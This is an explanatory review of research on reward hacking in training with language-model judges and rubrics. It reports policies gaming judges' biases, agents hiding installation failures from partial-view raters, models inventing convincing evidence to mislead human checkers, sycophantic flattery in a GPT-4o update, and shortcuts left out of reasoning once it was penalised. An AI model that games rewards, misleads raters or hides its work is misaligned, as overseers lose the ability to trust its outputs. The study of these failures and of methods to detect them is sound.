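Suppose the rubric for the question about the two medicines gives 5 points for saying whether they interact, 3 for recommending a pharmacist and 2 for clear language. A clear answer that recommends a pharmacist but never says whether the medicines interact should earn 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5. A careless judge might credit all three criteria and give it 1. An equally clear answer that recommends a pharmacist but wrongly says the medicines are safe together would also get 1, and there the judge would be applying the rubric correctly, because no criterion requires the statement to be true.

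If "the judge" means a careful reader of the rubric, and the cheaper model used in training takes the place of a reward model, then the careless verdict is a prediction error, because the careful reader would not give it. Rewarding the false answer is a judgement error, because the careful reader would reward it too.

The judge scores each response anew, but much of what determines the score is stored. Somebody chose the criteria before training, often by looking at reference answers, and the judge's weights and prompt usually stay fixed too. This stored part can become outdated when training changes the policy. Developers can also change the standard by switching to a new version of the judge or editing the rubric. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people, and notes that a change in the cases being judged is enough to cause this loss.

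### One known bias at a time

Real judges have many overlapping biases, which are hard to tell apart. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

They define reward hacking as occurring when training raises average bias while average quality stays level or falls. To separate bias from quality, they added a bias of their own. One judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge added 0.5 if it detected a particular feature. They trained the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the total and used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

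The bonus rewarded particular words, a set format, warm closing phrases or self-praise. Wang and colleagues tested each of the four on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by physicians. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were warm closings in instruction following and the set format in health answers, possibly because the policy rarely produced these features by chance.

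Since the bonus is always 0.5, the average gap between the two scores shows what fraction of answers receive it. A gap of 0.1 means that one answer in five does. Wang and colleagues place the start of hacking at the step where the gap reaches about 0.1 and the feature is also common among the top-scoring answers. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Range across thresholds | Early odds ratio |
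|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Set format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

After these points the total score kept rising, while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each task, hacking started later when the ratio was lower. Early training probably reinforces whatever accompanies good answers, including features unrelated to quality. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce this ordering in both tasks one time in 36.

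Most of the habits spread quickly once they started, but the set format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained policy for each habit, it produced the set format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

Hacking also reduced performance on separate tests. Training without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for particular words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with the bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. But some of the affected policies lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, a general test in which another language model compares answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model is also biased toward the same habits.

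The experiment tests one small policy, with one added bias at a time. The score without the bonus also comes from a language model with its own biases, so the measured gap is prediction error relative to that model's scores.

### Wrong credit and missing criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges without adding a bias to them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but never supplied rewards. On answers from the untrained policy, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the stronger judge agreed on 92% of both.

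Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. HealthBench scores support the panel's verdict. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

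A stronger judge reduced the prediction error but couldn't correct the rubric's flaws. When a panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original policy on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

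About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out, so a policy can satisfy such a rubric by writing more. The panel's verdicts without the rubric aren't the target either, and may reflect a dislike of long answers. However, Mahmoud and colleagues also counted more incorrect claims as the answers grew longer, which is harder to attribute to the panel's taste.

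### New versions of the judge

Developers who replace a judge often assume that the newer model will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column shows how much the top 30% of proposals changed between versions, beyond the change from rerunning a single version.

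| Judge | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Top 30% replaced | Turnover due to the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Qwen's scores mostly moved together. The new Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so its average score changed little even though the order of the proposals changed a lot. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still addressed the details of each.

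A uniform shift in a judge's scores makes no difference to training algorithms that only compare answers to the same question. A change in how the judge ranks those answers trains the policy toward different ones. A judge that gives every answer the same score provides no training signal.

Other tests also showed no consistent trend across newer or larger judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, agreement rose with one update of Claude Sonnet and fell by more with the next. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found a robust gain between adjacent sizes only from 1.7 to 4 billion.

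### Editing the rubric during training

A criterion stops being useful once every answer meets it, because it no longer separates better answers from worse ones. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write scripts, tracks this during training and revises the rubric in response. To test a revision, the experimenters split training into two branches at the same checkpoint, one using the old rubric and one using the new, and scored both with the same fixed metrics. The branch using the new rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone.

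Comparing scores over time requires a fixed metric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that if the rubric changes, a rise in score may reflect only that change.

### A judge tuned on 15 directories

Some teams adjust a judge's instructions until its scores match people's. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 while a second model kept rewriting its instructions. The tuned judge matched the human score exactly for 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning. With the same instructions, it matched the reference score for only 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories.

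The judge matched 12 of the original 15 cases and 28 of the set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15 with the same results, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Fifteen cases are also too few to establish an agreement rate, because even without any tuning, 12 matches would be compatible with a long-run rate from about 52% to 96%.

Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a model tuned on their scores labelled the other 39. The drop therefore mixes overfitting with a change in the source of the labels, as Wahi acknowledges.

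Over four rounds of rewriting the rubric with tighter definitions, extra rules and checking steps, agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking the judge to write its explanation before its score, with the criteria unchanged, then raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of five repositories.

### Optimising a prompt against the judge

Reward hacking can happen without changing a model's weights. In another of Wahi's systems, an optimiser rewrote the prompt of an agent that checks contracts. The judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a stored explanation from a human reviewer, and heavily weighted certain standard terms. The optimiser's new prompt made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding problems.

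Wrong labels did more direct damage. A data-loading bug had labelled some contract violations as compliant, so the judge marked the agent down for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

An optimised prompt is at least easy to read. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning on the same 30-billion-parameter model, using three tasks with flawed rewards. The first task rewarded the model for choosing a wrong answer hinted at in the question, and the second for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. In the third, the model had to build a chain of words and list possible flaws in it. The grader read those comments, so the model could get a higher reward by praising its own work.

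When a model hacked the reward often, its optimised prompt usually described the trick in plain language. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the trick less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the instructions that described the trick from the prompt lowered the proxy reward but raised the true reward, which Biddulph and Carroll could measure in these tasks.

The researchers had made both steps easier, however, by explicitly telling the optimiser to look for hacks in most runs and by telling the model that edited the prompts which hack to remove. Prompt optimisation needed far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning but failed to match its reward in two of the three tasks. It may be most useful for finding flaws in a reward before training on it.

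### When accurate rewards add up badly

A rubric's total score can be misleading even if every item is scored accurately. Suppose a policy can solve a problem at length and be right 60% of the time, or guess in a few words and be right 10% of the time. If the rubric gives one point for correctness and one for brevity, the long solution averages 0.6 points and the guess averages 1.1.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, with an answer key for correctness and a 200-token limit for brevity. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

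| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Giving brevity a small weight hardly helped, even though the solution in the example above would then score 0.54 and the guess only 0.19. The training algorithm divides each score by the spread of scores among answers to the same problem. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, the scores differ only because of length, and the division cancels the small weight.

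Li and colleagues' remedy gives a wrong answer 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. They did not test rubrics, but a rubric score is also a weighted sum, so easy criteria such as clear language could crowd out hard ones in the same way. A rubric could award points for the easy criteria only when the central claim is right, but the model scoring the answer would then have to judge that claim reliably.

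*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without dropout. In a test by Li and colleagues with three rewards, random dropping did not prevent a severe loss of correctness. Dropping criteria doesn't change which answers the judge overrates on average, and it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

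### Rubrics based on recorded outcomes

If a task's real outcome is on record, a team can write the rubric to predict it. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that handle customer-service requests. A database check had recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and an optimiser revised the rubric until a 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts agreed better with those records.

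On new tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, down from 17.3% with a generic rubric. This is a reduction of a third, or three attempts, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant.

This method can reduce judgement error because the records describe what happened rather than what somebody thought of it. But Quinn and colleagues tested the rubric only as a measure and did not train a policy against it. The recorded attempts also come from an earlier agent, so a later one could fail in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

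### A second judge held out of training

When a judge supplies no rewards, training does not push the policy to exploit that judge's particular mistakes. The judge can therefore reveal prediction error, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did. The panel members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts typically agree with each other.

A held-out judge that uses the same rubric will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel favoured the trained policy with the rubric but not without it. Judges can also make the same mistakes in applying the rubric. The weaker training judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer had left out, or mistook a related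 topic for the specific claim.

Adding judges, like adding reward models to an ensemble, helps only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that asking one judge repeatedly helps little because it tends to make the same mistakes each time.

*Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in the held-out judge would shift its whole score curve up or down but could not make the curve fall while the training score rises. That holds only if the bias is the same for all answers. A bias against long answers, for example, would lower the curve as long answers became more common. The paper concedes that the curves alone can't rule out that the judge's errors change with the policy. It also examined the answers themselves and found that they had become more repetitive and formulaic.

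### Auditing during training

Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs to find when hacking began. It could read the answers, the rubric and the total score, but not the score without the bonus. Its estimates for the six runs were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the gradual format case. A general coding agent using the same language model was off by 33 steps. Simpler monitors, which read a few answers from one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

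The agent worked on complete logs after training had ended, so these results don't show how early it would flag hacking during a run. They also don't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no other judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weaker judge's own score kept rising until the end of the run or nearly the end. The check is useful for deciding when to stop training, but it can't be used to find criteria missing from the rubric.

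An audit can also change the reward directly. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first train one model to find exploits in a reward model and another to recognise them. The second model then reduces the reward for suspicious answers while the policy trains. This lowered rates of flattery, padding and cheating on coding tests without making the policies less useful.

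These tests used conventional reward models. The auditor uses a reward model's internal activations, which a team usually can't see if it rents its judge from another company. The auditor also learns what good answers look like from stored human preferences, which Beigi and colleagues check against separate measures of each task. Without such measures, the audit would correct prediction error but could preserve the labellers' mistakes.

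### Retesting the judge

A team can check whether a new judge version differs from the old one by having both score the same stored answers. Zhang and Yang propose a test that uses about 200 scores. Under their test, the team rejects the new judge if it gives most answers the same score, rescores everything if the order of the answers has changed, and recalibrates if only the average has moved. Zhang and Yang applied the test to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and the result was to recalibrate. The two versions' scores fell on different sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the test proposals, but for 33% of the larger set. The test therefore identified the kind of change but understated its size.

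*Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell whether the judge or the system it scores has changed. Its test cases are a swapped judge and a stricter prompt. Stored answers stay the same, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. But because they stay the same, they can't show whether a fixed judge has become unreliable on the policy's new answers.

That requires people to label a fresh random sample. If the judge agrees with them on 80% of 200 current answers, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The team can use the same labels to correct the judge's average, as described earlier. If it rewrites the judge's prompt instead, it should rerun the judge on older labelled answers, because *PromptOps* warns that fixing new failures can break cases the judge used to get right.

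## Raters who are misled or flattered: when fresh labels do not help

Checking a model judge against people works only if the people are right. Raters, the people who judge a system's outputs, may see only part of what the system did, have only a few minutes to check it, or enjoy being told they are right. Asking such raters about every new output removes the error in predicting their judgements, but not the errors in the judgements themselves. Training can then reward the system for getting raters to overrate its outputs.

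### When the judge sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a judge who sees less than the AI system does. For example, the judge may read only a log of an AI agent installing software. The judge forms a belief about what probably happened and scores the run by its average value under that belief. The judge's choices between two runs follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with these believed values in place of the true ones.

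For a single run, let E⁺ be the amount by which the judge overestimates its value, or zero if they don't, and let E⁻ be the amount by which they underestimate it, or zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

apparent value = true value + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

The last two terms together are the judgement error. Suppose the log depends only on what happened, and the team has unlimited comparisons. Standard RLHF then finds the policy with the highest apparent value. If this differs from the policy with the highest true value, it has a higher apparent value than that policy but a lower true value. By the equation, the judge must overestimate the RLHF policy more than the truly best one, underestimate it less, or both.

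Lang and colleagues call the two possibilities *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. In deceptive inflation, a policy raises its apparent value while increasing the average overestimate. In overjustification, it reduces the average underestimate but lowers the true value. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with a supervisor describing last week's work. The supervisor learns more than from a 15-minute summary, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next. A system can meet either definition without intending anything, and both problems also arise with DPO.

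### A hidden installation failure

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts another point because the user dislikes it.

A successful run is therefore worth 11, a logged failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or stopped after the driver, which would be worth 1. A judge who thinks these equally likely values the silent log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the policies compare as follows:

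| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. That policy's apparent value is 1.5 too high, entirely because of judgement error. More labels from this judge would only give a more precise estimate of a silent log's apparent value, which is −2.

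Hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the judge thinks a silent log has more than a 5/6 chance of concealing a failure. But suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the judge thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of concealing a failure. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the judge values its silent log at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the errors is worth −2.5, and the judge values it at −2.5 too, so RLHF selects that policy. This is overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail because the log will show that it isn't hiding anything.

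A judge who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, though Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. For instance, a judge who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and always hides failures would read every silent log as a failure. A judge's beliefs about the policy can therefore become outdated, just as a stored label can, and a fresh label based on outdated beliefs contains the same error as before.

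A model's written reasoning is also only a partial record of what it does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized this reasoning for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Modelling what the judge believes

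Lang and colleagues propose keeping the judge's labels but reinterpreting them. An ordinary reward model treats a preference for a silent log as a preference for whatever the agent did. If the team knows what the judge believes on seeing each log, it can instead look for values of the underlying events that explain the judge's choices when averaged with those beliefs as weights.

This doesn't always identify the target. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both versions add 10 points, but if the judge thinks them equally likely, the team can learn only their average from the labels. Values of 30 with suppression and −10 without would fit every comparison equally well, so more data from this judge could not rule them out, and a policy trained on them would suppress errors. The paper calls this problem *ambiguity* and proves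 that, when the team has unlimited comparisons and knows the judge's beliefs exactly, nothing else prevents it from identifying the target up to a harmless constant.

In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, an add-on called NumPy. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails. If the judge is 90% confident that a log with no mention of NumPy means it was installed, standard RLHF teaches the agent to skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it. If the judge is only 10% confident, the agent learns to print a long log that the judge would prefer not to see. Here the judge's choices contain enough information to determine the values, and modelling the judge's beliefs led to the best policy in both cases.

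Lang and colleagues used a simulated judge to test four combinations of success rates and beliefs across the two examples. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the labels left the answer ambiguous. The corrected version failed in the case shown in the table above, where the agent continued to hide errors.

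The correction also requires the team to know what the judge believes. Where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. But beliefs vary from judge to judge, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the judge's expectations about features that matter. A team could also combine many quick judgements of the log with a few slower inspections of the whole run, or let the judge question the system about what the log leaves out. That last option would require a way to find out what the system represents about the world, which is an unsolved problem.

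### Three minutes to check an answer

Judges can also be misled when they have all the evidence but too little time to use it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this with real people.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and several people had established the correct answers without a time limit. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

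The experimenters hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering for the first task and 10 students who knew the programming language for the second. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

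The training rewards did not come from these people. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on earlier human verdicts on similar arguments, and another on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programming task, a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people typically checked programs with a few simple tests.

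| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The third column gives the false-positive rate, calculated only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. After training with the first reward, the readers were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random.

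A lack of effort did not explain the rise in errors either. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds against 540. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming.

The trained reading model still invented evidence, but the inventions were more convincing and fewer of its arguments were self-contradictory. The programs became harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One later program passed every test its judge wrote but 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

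The models had learned to satisfy a stored reward, and the same habits won approval from people who had no part in that reward. Judges held out of training can usually reveal prediction error, but these judges shared the reward's weaknesses. If the team had continued training on fresh labels from them, many of those labels would have favoured wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, and the models' wrong answers misled people much less. This is evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, though a team can train this way only when it already has the correct answers.

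### Stories cut short

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but had no way to check it.

The policy received only the beginning of each story because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, although the model could have read 4,096. When the critics used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the shortened stories, it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the questions. In the critics' repeat of the original training, the policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. If a policy usually can't know the answer and its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones,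 training can teach it little except how to sound convincing.

The critics then repeated the setting with general preferences. They gave the full stories to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling as it had when they repeated the original setup, so shortening the stories doesn't explain that decline on its own.

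According to the critics, the original experimenters defended the missing information as a realistic part of the design, because human judges often have limited information too. In Lang's terms, a reward model that never sees the story is an extreme case of partial observation. But the published paper doesn't mention the cuts, and its central claim is that the misleading behaviour arose under ordinary training. A team training a model in the ordinary way would try to avoid questions its policy can't answer.

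Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in practice. Their own test is also limited, because it covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a milder fault, and nobody has reported a corrected run. The original study therefore shows that a badly informed reward can produce outputs that mislead people, but its false-positive rates are a poor guide to what a well-informed reward would produce.

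### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

Users of a commercial chatbot judge its answers under looser conditions than either group in that experiment, because they have no answer key and may approve of an answer because it agrees with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The company has published two accounts of what happened.

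OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

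A calculation shows how an added reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while a reward based on users' thumbs ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 15% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.585 to 0.56. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.57. Two new signals that both favour the flattering answer could therefore each pass a separate test at 15% and still reverse the ranking when a team combines them.

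Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The A/B test collected fresh judgements of the new model's own answers, but these came from users, as did the ratings behind the thumbs reward, so they could show that users liked the answers but not whether the answers were good for them.

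Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

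OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, what its tests found and why it went ahead, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. It says that each change may have contributed, but calls this an "early assessment", and it says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, had said more firmly that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a test that removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

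OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measured results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. In its first account, it had promised to revise how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

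### Judging after the outcome

One way to measure longer-term satisfaction is to ask people again once they know how things turned out. *RLHS* tests a version of this called *hindsight simulation*, in which a model simulates the outcome before the judge gives feedback.

In the main experiment, a chatbot in an online shop advises a customer who has to choose among three products. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the chatbot can see the products' features. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model plays the customer, talks to chatbots from two shops and decides what to buy. In ordinary training, it then picks the shop that served it better. In training with hindsight, it is first told whether the product it bought has the required feature.

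The experimenters scored each decision separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with customer ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method and feedback | Customer rating | True value |
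|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot trained by reinforcement learning earned almost perfect ratings, but it claimed that products had features they lacked. Its customers' decisions scored −0.71 on average. Since no decision can score below −1, at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Hindsight training led to lower ratings but better purchases.

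The experimenters then tested two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight, on 200 people who shopped for assigned products and later learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Immediate ratings on a five-point scale were almost identical, at 3.74 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight chatbot. After people learned the outcome, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. Regret rates, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, were 64% for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23% for the hindsight chatbot. Nobody spent their own money, so the study did not measure satisfaction with a real purchase.

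Hindsight helps because the chatbot's claims no longer affect what the judge believes about the outcome. *RLHS* argues that this holds even with an inaccurate simulator, as long as the simulator predicts the state of the world without seeing the conversation. When the chatbot's own underlying model, which is much smaller, simulated the outcomes, the true value after reinforcement learning was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 obtained with the large model and far above −0.71.

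But checking whether a television has a listed feature is easy to simulate. To judge advice about two uncommon medicines, the simulator would have to predict correctly whether they interact. If it wrongly predicts that a combination is safe, the error is now in the simulator instead of the judge. The chatbot can't make that error worse by talking, but it can still be rewarded for recommending the combination.

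The simulation must also run long enough. According to the paper, stopping after N steps causes an error of at most γ^(N+1) × D/(1 − γ), where D is the range of possible rewards per step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If D is 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 9 with no follow-up, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The calculation assumes that the judge sees accurate outcomes and later steps matter less. Long chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations, a limitation noted in the paper.

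Real outcomes would reduce the judgement error by avoiding the simulator's mistakes, but they take time to arrive, so the team would have only old labels. If the advice is about which job to take, a label based on the following year describes a policy that may be a year out of date.

Hindsight can also leave the judge with partial information. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have learned that it had the right racks, but not that the cheaper one had them too. The experimenters also tried revealing full information about all three products, which they could do because they had written the product list. Someone who chooses one job over another usually never finds out how the other would have gone.
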